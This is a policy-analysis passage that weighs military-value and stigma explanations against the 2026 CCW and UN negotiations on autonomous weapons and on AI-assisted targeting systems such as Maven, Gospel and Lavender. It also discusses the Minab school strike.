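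A government deciding whether to accept a ban has to estimate the weapon's value over many years. If it expects software to improve, it may refuse to give up autonomous hunting even though a person with a good video link can do the job today. If it expects enemies to fool the software with decoys or paint, it may think it is giving up little. The estimate for missile defence is the most reliable, because navies have relied on automatic guns for decades. Estimates made in 2026 for hunting and swarms could be badly wrong by the time a treaty came into force.

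## What each explanation predicts for rules on autonomous weapons

What a military would lose under a ban on autonomous weapons depends on which weapons the ban covers. A ship without automatic guns could not stop some missiles in time, whereas an army without drones that pick out individual soldiers would mostly need more operators. Each explanation therefore predicts which rules the great powers are likely to accept, and the negotiations in New York and Geneva in autumn 2026 offer an early test of those predictions.

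### If military value decides

The substitution explanation predicts that no great power will accept a ban on all autonomous targeting, because such a ban would cover the automatic guns that the ships of all three rely on.

The substitutes explanation predicts that resistance to narrower rules will vary by task and country. Countries would strongly resist limits on drones that hunt across a wide area, which are hardest to replace when jamming is heavy, and on swarms when crews are scarce. Russia would resist most because it lacks the satellite links to keep operators in control of distant drones. China would resist a little less than the United States because it would fight over Taiwan from its own coast.

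Some rules should take very little military capability away from the great powers. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't plan an attack around it, so a ban on unpredictable weapons takes away almost nothing. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would take away more, but piloted drones and artillery already do that job. Under this explanation, great powers *could* accept such rules, but whether they would also depends on the other terms in the inequality p × d + s > v.

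The term p is likely to be low for any rule on autonomous targeting. A drone that follows a truck chosen by its pilot may have the same motor, camera and warhead as one that chooses the truck itself. An inspector who counted the drones would not learn which kind they were, and a software update could turn one kind into the other overnight. A state that fears its rivals' autonomous weapons therefore has little reason to trust a ban to remove them.

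Suppose, with invented numbers again, that autonomous missile defence is worth 9 to a state, autonomous hunting 6 and autonomous attacks on people 1. A treaty that bans all three has a v of 16. If p is 0.25, d is 8 and s is 3, the left side is 0.25 × 8 + 3 = 5, which is less than 16, so the state refuses. A treaty that bans only attacks on people has a v of 1. Even if d falls to 2 and s to 1, the left side is 0.25 × 2 + 1 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the state accepts. Campaigners who insist on a single treaty covering all three uses may therefore lose a ban on attacks on people that the state would have accepted.

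### If stigma can outweigh military value

The normative explanation predicts more about the order of events. Under it, stigma can build for years while the great powers still refuse a treaty, so a growing majority in favor of one would be an early stage of success. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states, or roughly 64 countries. But they also require support from the states without which the norm would fail, and for autonomous weapons these probably include at least one great power.

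A shocking attack should influence policy, and so should a convincing comparison of autonomous weapons with gas, mines or blinding lasers. If a government changed its policy soon after either, while its weapons and enemies stayed the same, substitutes could hardly explain the change. A treaty that the great powers refused to join might still restrain them, as the mine treaty partly did, because their officials would have to justify weapons that most other countries had renounced.

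### Outcomes that fit both

Much of what one would expect to see by 2026 fits either explanation. If no great power has accepted a ban, the weapons may be too valuable to give up, or the stigma against them may be too new. If most small states support a treaty, they may be spreading a norm or giving up weapons they never expected to own. Great-power leaders who praise human control may feel pressure to do so, or may do so because it doesn't commit them to anything.

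Even a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would do little to show which explanation is right. These weapons are among the easiest for armies to replace, and the ones most people find most repugnant. Supporters of each explanation would claim the ban as evidence for it, with some justification.

We can tell the explanations apart only if one of the two quantities changes while the other doesn't. For example, Russia might launch its own satellite network, which would lower v without changing anyone's moral views, or a massacre might raise s without changing any army's equipment.

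### New York and Geneva, autumn 2026

In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts had been working on the text under the CCW since 2024. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the experts' final report understated their progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

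On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, but not China, as the five opponents.

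A government can vote for "an instrument" without committing to a binding one, and support shrinks as the question gets more specific. By September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 130 states that favoured a binding instrument in general, but only 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count of 98. Jurist describes these more cautiously as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

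Support for a binding instrument was weaker among the most active governments than among states overall. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the March talks, 13 supported one, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. That is half, compared with about two thirds of the world's states. Countries probably speak more often when they have something to lose, so the comparison slightly favours the substitution explanation.

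The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol in 2028. A clear majority backed his plan early in the week. The United States proposed taking five years and preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

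Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority had to keep weakening its own text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes through the last night. He is a professional advocate for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. The text first called for a "protocol", then for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then it dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

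The experts now have until 2028 to draft something, and members will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### How the predictions compare with the record

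The substitution explanation's main prediction held up well. No great power agreed even to negotiate a binding treaty, let alone to ban autonomous targeting. The predicted order of how strongly each power would resist was also roughly right. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats accused Russia of filibustering, saw the Americans as seeking a compromise, and counted China among the countries that supported a new protocol or would consider one.

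The order is weaker evidence than it seems, because under a consensus rule a single opponent can block a decision. Once Russia had blocked the word "negotiate", the United States and China no longer had to show how far they would have gone. Russia's head of delegation also reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That sounds like a general policy of obstruction, which is little evidence of which weapons Russia's generals think they need.

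Accounts of the middle powers' positions are inconsistent. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists France and Germany among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but its November summary groups both with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that resisted being bound. France and Germany may have been willing to open negotiations without committing to an outcome, or one of the summaries may be wrong. The middle powers' positions therefore should not be used as evidence for either explanation.

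Stigma seems to be growing, as the normative explanation predicts, but there is little sign that shocking events caused the growth. The number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' text rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 in September 2026. Of the 30 that joined, 26 did so at the March session, where African governments made a joint statement. Weeks earlier, in February, an American attack that drew on AI-assisted targeting had hit a school in Minab, Iran. That strike may have moved some governments, though the campaign for signatures had started the year before. Only four more states joined after a Russian drone that had chosen its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July.

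The great powers do not yet seem very embarrassed. The United States abstains on the yearly UN resolution backing the mine treaty, but it and Russia voted against the one on autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because the first resolution praised an existing treaty and the second asked for a new one. Still, a government that feared serious political damage could have joined the nine that abstained. Either explanation fits the American report that in November, during the week of the Geneva conference, President Trump and President Xi discussed the need for human control.

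### China's definition and the Red Cross proposal

China has sometimes sounded friendlier to a ban than the other great powers because it defines the forbidden weapon so narrowly. In a paper for the CCW in 2018, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It works without any human intervention from start to finish.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
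- It kills without distinguishing between targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and may outgrow what people expected of it.

Few armies would want a weapon that could turn on its owner's troops and that nobody could call back. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which it defined in roughly these terms, but not on developing them. In 2022 it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, and the unacceptable kind had much the same features. A ban on these terms would resemble the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, which also required its members to give up almost nothing. This part of the record fits the substitution explanation best.

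The experts' September report uses a much wider definition. It covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target "without the need to refer the issue to a human being", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Read literally, that includes a ship's gun in automatic mode. Governments could accept such a wide definition because the report attached no ban to it.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only for a set time, in a set area and where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off.

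The great powers should give up fairly little military capability under the two bans, for the reasons already given. Automatic missile defence could probably continue under the limits, since a ship's gun fires at missiles, usually far from civilians, while its crew stands by. They would give up more by accepting a requirement for human supervision. A drone that hunts for trucks on its own is most useful when jammers have cut its radio link, and then nobody can supervise it or call it off. If military value determines which rules governments accept, they should therefore argue hardest over supervision and concede the two bans fairly easily.

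The great powers have not so far conceded even bans on weapons they could do without. Russia objected to any mention of prohibitions, although it could have asked to limit them to such weapons. This doesn't refute the substitution explanation, which doesn't imply that states will accept every ban of this kind. The United States, for example, defended blinding lasers for nine years although it could do without them. But Russia's objection does count somewhat against the weaker version of the explanation, which predicts that such bans should at least be easier to get. Russia may fear that a narrow ban would expand once negotiations began, or see no reason to concede anything to governments that support Ukraine.

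### The dispute over blinding lasers

When told that great powers won't ban autonomous weapons, campaigners often point to blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had fielded them widely. Human Rights Watch called its study of that ban *Precedent for Preemption*. Crootof replied that the comparison fails because armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did, whereas autonomous weapons offer something nothing else can.

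She is right about autonomous weapons as a class. Nothing in the blinding-laser case suggests that the United States would have given up a weapon as hard to replace as automatic missile defence. The negotiators in Vienna exempted laser range-finders because they too were hard to replace.

But her reply treats all autonomous weapons alike, though some of their uses have good substitutes. A protocol that banned autonomous attacks on people but exempted missile defence and lock-on guidance would closely resemble the narrow laser protocol. The campaigners also better explain the 1995 laser protocol, since a ban requiring little sacrifice had been available for years and the United States accepted one only under pressure. The precedent therefore supports a narrow protocol and a campaign to get it, but not the general ban for which people usually cite it.

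Even the narrow version would be harder to achieve now. In early 1995 the United States was almost alone in opposing a laser protocol, but in 2026 Russia sided with it, which made its opposition easier to sustain. The ban would also no longer be pre-emptive. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these weapons "are already in use and being further developed".

The protocol would also need a distinction that engineers can apply. A laser that burns retinas differs physically from a range-finder, at least roughly, but a drone that recognises trucks may need only new training images to recognise people. A drone that destroys a truck also usually kills the driver. An anti-personnel ban would have to depend on what the software is trained to recognise, and outsiders could seldom check that before an attack.

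### Practice before law

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, think that scholars pay too much attention to diplomats. Armies also create norms when they develop, test and use weapons, because these routines gradually establish what counts as appropriate. Bode and Huelss call these procedural norms, and warn that they can contradict both the basic principles that governments profess and what the public thinks legitimate.

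Automatic air defence shows how military practice could set the standard for human control. Sailors have worked for decades beside guns that choose their own targets but can be switched off. Navies can tell diplomats that a person with an off switch already exercises human control, a standard nobody had to negotiate. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders to work out through practice what is appropriate.

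This reverses Price's argument that stigma kept gas from becoming useful. In the inequality, each deployment that passes without protest lowers s, and the training, doctrine and spare parts that come with it raise v. If Bode and Huelss are right, a two-year delay therefore favours the states that want no ban, even if nobody changes their mind. The American government is already moving ahead, having announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer in September.

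History supports them only in part, because using a weapon can create stigma as well as wear it down. Unrestricted submarine warfare did become normal through practice, even for the United States, which had once condemned it. But armies had used gas and mines on a huge scale before the campaigns against them succeeded, and the victims were much of the reason those campaigns were persuasive.

Which of these happens may depend on whether people can see what the weapon did. Gas and mines leave injuries that identify them. An autonomous drone kills with ordinary explosive, so a survivor cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target. In Zaporizhzhia it took an analysis of the wreckage to find out. The normalisation argument is therefore probably stronger for autonomous weapons than it would have been for mines. But normalisation has not happened yet, since activists themselves told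 the Associated Press that these drones have struck only in some instances and have not been widely rolled out.

### Public opinion

Løvold reports that 94 per cent of people polled in Britain favoured a treaty to "control" AI weapons, with similarly strong support in France and Germany. The survey firm Dynata conducted the poll with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Earlier polling by Ipsos found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries.

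Such figures show that a treaty would be popular, which helps a government that already wants one, but they are little guide to what a government that doesn't want one will do. Hardly anyone opposes "control", and respondents don't have to give up soldiers or territory to support it. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, ran two survey experiments on Americans that included military stakes. Respondents were markedly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and to use them if this would protect American troops. The surveys on nuclear weapons similarly found that objections weaken as the military advantage grows.

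Whether Washington and Moscow accept rules on autonomous weapons depends on what their officials expect to suffer for refusing. Both governments voted against the October resolution in the same month as the Dynata poll, so they evidently did not expect to suffer much.

### A treaty without the great powers

After the Geneva conference, Løvold wrote that serious governments would have to look elsewhere. While the talks were still running, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that some campaign groups wanted a process outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says states can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months. The mine treaty took about 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing.

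Enough states would be willing to begin an open process outside the CCW. It could include the six non-members among the 76 states that want to negotiate on the experts' text. On the last day in Geneva, Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair because several non-members had been excluded from the negotiations. But the 163 votes in New York were for talks in a forum where the great powers have a veto, and some of those governments would probably not follow the campaign to another forum.

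Bot Mutiny lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would consider a new protocol, although few armies gain more from AI-guided drones than Ukraine's. Under the CCW, a protocol could in principle bind Russia too, so p × d might be worth something to Ukraine. Ukraine would gain nothing in return from a treaty that Russia stayed out of, and neither would the five countries that have just left the mine ban for fear of Russia.

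At first, the treaty would also require less of its members than the mine ban did. Finland had a million mines to destroy, while most of the states likely to join an autonomous weapons treaty have few such weapons or none. Its value to them would come later, because any army will soon be able to get software that runs on a $100 computer. Governments also give up a weapon more easily before they have bought it.

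It is much less certain that such a treaty would restrain the great powers. The mine treaty seems to have contributed to American restrictions, but these lasted only until a president opposed them, and the treaty did not stop Russia from using mines. Autonomy is also harder for outsiders to detect. A mine in the ground proves that somebody laid it, whereas a government accused of autonomous targeting can reply that an operator approved the strike. Such denials would at least show that stigma had grown, since neither the United States nor Russia seems to feel much need to make them today.

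### Events that would tell the explanations apart

The experts' meetings in 2027 and 2028 should produce better evidence than the autumn of 2026 did, because governments will have to argue about particular rules.

| Possible event | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Russia accepts limits on autonomous hunting after it gains reliable satellite links, with no new scandal or campaign | Substitution |
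| The great powers accept bans on unpredictable weapons and attacks on people, but reject human supervision of jammed drones | Substitution, though stigma could also explain the bans |
| The great powers refuse a ban on attacking people even though their planners see little use for such weapons | Neither; it would count against the weaker version of substitution |
| A great power changes its policy within months of a notorious attack, while its arsenal and enemies stay the same | Stigma |
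| States sign a treaty outside the CCW, and the United States or China then cancels weapons its forces still want | Stigma |
| A great power gives up autonomous hunting although its records show no acceptable alternative, and keeps to this in a war against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Stigma; it would refute the strict version of substitution |
| A great power openly defends autonomous attacks on people and suffers no political damage | Substitution, since s would be close to zero |

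The fourth event would need careful interpretation, because armies can also learn from a notorious attack that a weapon is unreliable. A government that dropped the weapon for that reason would have lowered its estimate of v. Only internal papers from the weeks after the attack could show whether officials were worried about the victims and press coverage or about their own troops.

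## What each explanation predicts for AI-enabled command systems

An AI-enabled command system only advises people in a headquarters, who then fire ordinary weapons, so it leaves no evidence of its role at the scene of an attack. By contrast, investigators in Zaporizhzhia could learn from a drone's wreckage that it had chosen its own target. Armies already use command software to find and rank targets for conventional bombs and missiles, and it could also help a government decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The substitution explanation predicts that great powers will readily agree to keep people in charge of a nuclear launch but will not ban software that recommends conventional targets.

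### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

A president can already order a nuclear strike, so software that took over the decision would save almost no labour. It could also start a war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, but a machine programmed to retaliate might have launched. The marginal value (v) of automating the launch decision is therefore close to zero or negative, so slight stigma should be enough to make great powers renounce it.

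The United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). They did not define human control or provide any way to check it, and neither country gave up any publicly known system. Downs and his colleagues would call this a shallow agreement.

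Mexico then proposed a UN resolution demanding the same of every nuclear-armed state, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although several had already endorsed the principle. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

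In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, Britain and the United States object that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, while repeating their commitment to human control. Russia, Israel and North Korea did not join this statement, so it is not evidence of their motives. Japan, which abstained, also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). At the same meeting, Egypt complained that Mexico had already weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

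The resolution covers more than the Lima statement, which may explain some of the opposition. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole system of command, control and communications, and urges governments to publish doctrines that guarantee it. Parts of that system sort warnings from radars and satellites, a task for which software may be hard to replace. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that older AI techniques are already in use there. Accepting outside rules on warning software could therefore set back even a government that loses nothing by keeping the president in charge of a launch.

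But this cannot be the whole explanation. Britain, France and the United States promise human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, a commitment that also goes well beyond the launch order. The American vote fits a wider change of policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. Its delegates said the newer text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Their objection was to UN rules on AI in general and had little to do with automated launch.

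The narrow promise that leaders made to each other supports the substitution explanation. The record counts somewhat against the weaker version, because six nuclear powers voted against a non-binding resolution that would have required them to give up little. They also had little to gain from accepting it. Without inspections, the resolution would not have made their rivals' command systems any safer, so p × d was close to zero, and they evidently expected little stigma for voting no.

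The assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The treaty's members have no nuclear weapons to automate, so their support is weak evidence of how stigma affects governments that have them.

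### Short warning times

The argument that people already do this job holds only if they have enough time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine might take ten or fifteen minutes. Officers need some of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president. The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier weapons were shortening the time available, and that the United States should consider an automated response.

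The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. By most accounts, its Perimeter system could detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the loss of contact with the high command. It would then pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. The Soviet government apparently kept people in the last step even though it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack.

Missile submarines hidden at sea are a substitute for automated launch because they also protect a state's ability to retaliate. They can strike back hours or days after an attack, so a government that has them doesn't need to launch within minutes. They are a better substitute for the United States than for a country whose submarines are few or easy to track. If China or Russia lost confidence in its submarines, automated launch would become more valuable to it.

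False alarms are still a strong argument against automation. Suppose, hypothetically, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a surprise attack that would prevent any human response, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm that fools the software. On average, an automated system would start ten wars by mistake for every real attack it answered. Better sensors would improve the ratio, but governments have little data to estimate either probability because no one has ever launched such an attack.

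Short warning times are more likely to encourage automation in the steps before the decision. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat quoted by Karim (2026) in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI could identify threats faster and more accurately, but fears that its speed will also leave leaders less time to deliberate. *P5 perspectives* warns that fear of falling behind rivals might push nuclear states into adopting AI before they know it is reliable. A president with six minutes and one computer-generated assessment still makes the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but the assessment may already have determined the choice.

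### From sensor data to an approved strike

Conventional targeting involves far more decisions. A system that recommends targets typically works in stages, though the details vary and armies keep many of them secret:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals supply data, along with older intelligence files.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that resemble those it learned from, such as launchers, and gives each a confidence score.
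3. Other software combines reports that seem to concern the same object. A vehicle in a photograph and a radio signal from the same field may become one entry on a map.
4. The system ranks the entries by importance, urgency and confidence.
5. It suggests a weapon for each target, depending on which aircraft or missiles are within range and what damage they would do.
6. Staff check the target's identity, the likely harm to civilians and lists of protected sites, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.
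7. The order goes to a crew, and new images of the damage go back into the system.

Errors at the second stage can put many false targets on the list even if the software seems accurate. Suppose it scans 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. It finds 90 of those and wrongly marks 99 (1 per cent) of the other 9,900. The list then contains 189 targets, and more than half are wrong. Combining the images with other intelligence should remove many of the errors, but if that intelligence is out of date, it may confirm them instead.

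Human reviewers have to catch the remaining errors. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 189 entries would need more than 31 hours, while one who spent 20 seconds on each would finish in about an hour. Much of the speed that makes the software attractive can therefore come from rushing the review that protects civilians.

### What the software adds in Iran and Gaza

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video automatically. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies and which covers most of the stages above. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, provides the best public estimate of the system's value. It reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the targeting staff of roughly 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

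This advantage was in speed and labour, not judgement. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since. Even a program that makes more mistakes than an analyst can be valuable if it searches thousands of images in the time the analyst takes to search ten.

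In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One person approving all of them would have had 86 seconds per target, while 20 people sharing the work would have had almost half an hour per target. The total therefore does not show that officers merely clicked through a list. It also does not show how many targets the software found, because planners normally prepare lists of fixed targets long before a war.

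Israel has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that during the 2021 fighting in Gaza such software generated 100 new targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. Human staff could hardly match that rate. The figures do not measure how many of the additional targets had much military importance.

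Another Israeli system, Lavender, is much more controversial. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, the software marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly checking that he was a man, although the army knew that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

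The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must check each target independently. The officers agreed on many details, which gives their account some weight, but outsiders cannot check it against the army's logs. If the error rate was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there wrongly, though Israel did not necessarily attack all of them.

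### Whether a few seconds of approval is restraint

The substitution explanation predicts that no great power will ban AI-enabled command systems, because the human alternative is slow and expensive. But it suggests they would accept a rule that a person must approve each strike. They already claim to follow one, and it would restrict them little unless it also specifies what that person must do.

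A rule that a human must decide could be widely adopted and obeyed yet have almost no effect. An officer who checks only that a suspect is male will catch the women on the list but hardly any of the wrongly identified men. A better measure is the share of the software's mistakes that reviewers reject. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers reject only one in a hundred, they miss at least nine-tenths of the errors.

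A stricter rule might be less burdensome than armies suggest. With seven officers on duty around the clock, an army could check 1,000 targets in a day, spending ten minutes on each. Spending four hours on each would require about 167 people on duty at any moment, or 500 working in three shifts. That is a large staff, but only a quarter of the one that Maven reportedly replaced, and they could do much of the work on fixed targets before a war. An army could therefore use the software to search for targets and still give people time to check them.

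We expect armies to resist any minimum review time more for moving targets than for buildings. A missile launcher may drive away while an analyst waits for a second image, so four hours of checking would effectively let it escape. A treaty that applied the same minimum to both kinds of target would therefore require armies to give up much more than one that covered only fixed sites.

Supporters of these systems can also argue that software may protect civilians. It could compare every proposed target with lists of schools and hospitals, or warn that the newest image of a target is years old, and it would not get tired. This is a good argument against banning the software, but it doesn't justify reducing the human check, because an army can use the time saved either to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

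### The Minab school strike

The normative explanation predicts that rules on responsibility could become stricter after a disaster. A government might accept a vague promise of human control until people see what it can allow, then demand named approvers, minimum checks or records that investigators can examine.

The obvious candidate is the attack on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Newsweek puts the number of children killed at about 120. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before his government had finished investigating.

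Erfan's article, from a newsletter hostile to Trump, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since it was only one of several causes they gave. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French site Developpez, also overstates it in the title. The article adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

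Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model from the American firm Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

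These accounts do not necessarily conflict. A program can work as designed and still recommend striking a school if its files describe the building as military. People made similar mistakes before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials relied on outdated maps and misidentified the building. Critics of Maven therefore need to show not only that the image was old but also that the software hid its age, gave the target false credibility or led the Pentagon to remove staff who would have caught the mistake.

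The reported staffing cuts make the last possibility especially important. Erfan writes that the Pentagon had gutted its office for protecting civilians, and that the targeting system did work that used to take analysts hours. If so, software had become a substitute for careful checking. Rebuilding that staff would take time, so the software would be even harder to give up in the next war.

Outsiders still cannot settle these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, describes an independent investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the attack. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

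Nine months after the attack, there is little public sign that the rules have become stricter. The United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in October and resisted a binding treaty in November. The UN announced an initiative on military AI in October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). But the General Assembly had arranged 2026 talks on the subject before the school was hit, so the Minab attack did not prompt all the diplomacy that followed it.

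The norm could still strengthen later, since campaigns against older weapons took years. The inquiry's publication would be a better test than the attack, because governments would then have an official account to respond to. If the inquiry blamed the software and the Pentagon introduced minimum checks even though they slowed targeting, that would be good evidence for stigma. If the Pentagon only bought newer images and kept the same rate of attack, the change would be easier to explain as an effort to hit the right targets.

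### Why software in a headquarters is harder to stigmatise

As with autonomous drones, the victims' injuries do not show what part software played. Campaigners against targeting software also have to explain a chain of data and decisions, most of it secret, before people can understand what they want to ban.

Responsibility also spreads across many people. An intelligence agency may have left an old record in the database, a contractor's program may have ranked the target highly, and an officer may have approved the strike in a hurry, so each can blame the others. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer calls the attack an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a system like this is harder to condemn than a drone that picks its own victims, because the public has no obvious place to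 direct its anger.

Inspectors would also need the exact version of the software, the data it used that day, and records of what the officer saw and for how long. Those records would reveal intelligence sources and future targets, so a government has strong reasons to refuse access. Secure logs would help a country's own courts and legislators, but rival governments would rarely see them. Secrecy therefore lowers both p and s in the inequality p × d + s > v, while v remains high.

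### Voluntary declarations

Governments have mostly responded with non-binding declarations. Signatories typically promise to keep people responsible, test their systems and ensure that military AI complies with the law of war. The great powers have become less willing to sign even these declarations.

| Date | Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
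| 2023 | American-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions | Made it | Made it | Not involved |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Abstained | Against |
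| February 2026 | Declaration at the third summit, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña signed the declaration, according to Reuters. About 60 had supported the Seoul text less than two years earlier, so the norm was losing support even before Minab. The declaration was not binding, so the United States could have signed it and kept using Maven.

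The United States stopped signing after its government changed in January 2025 and the new administration proved much more hostile to international rules on AI. Neither a new weapon nor a lost substitute explains the change. American policy on mines also shifted from one president to the next.

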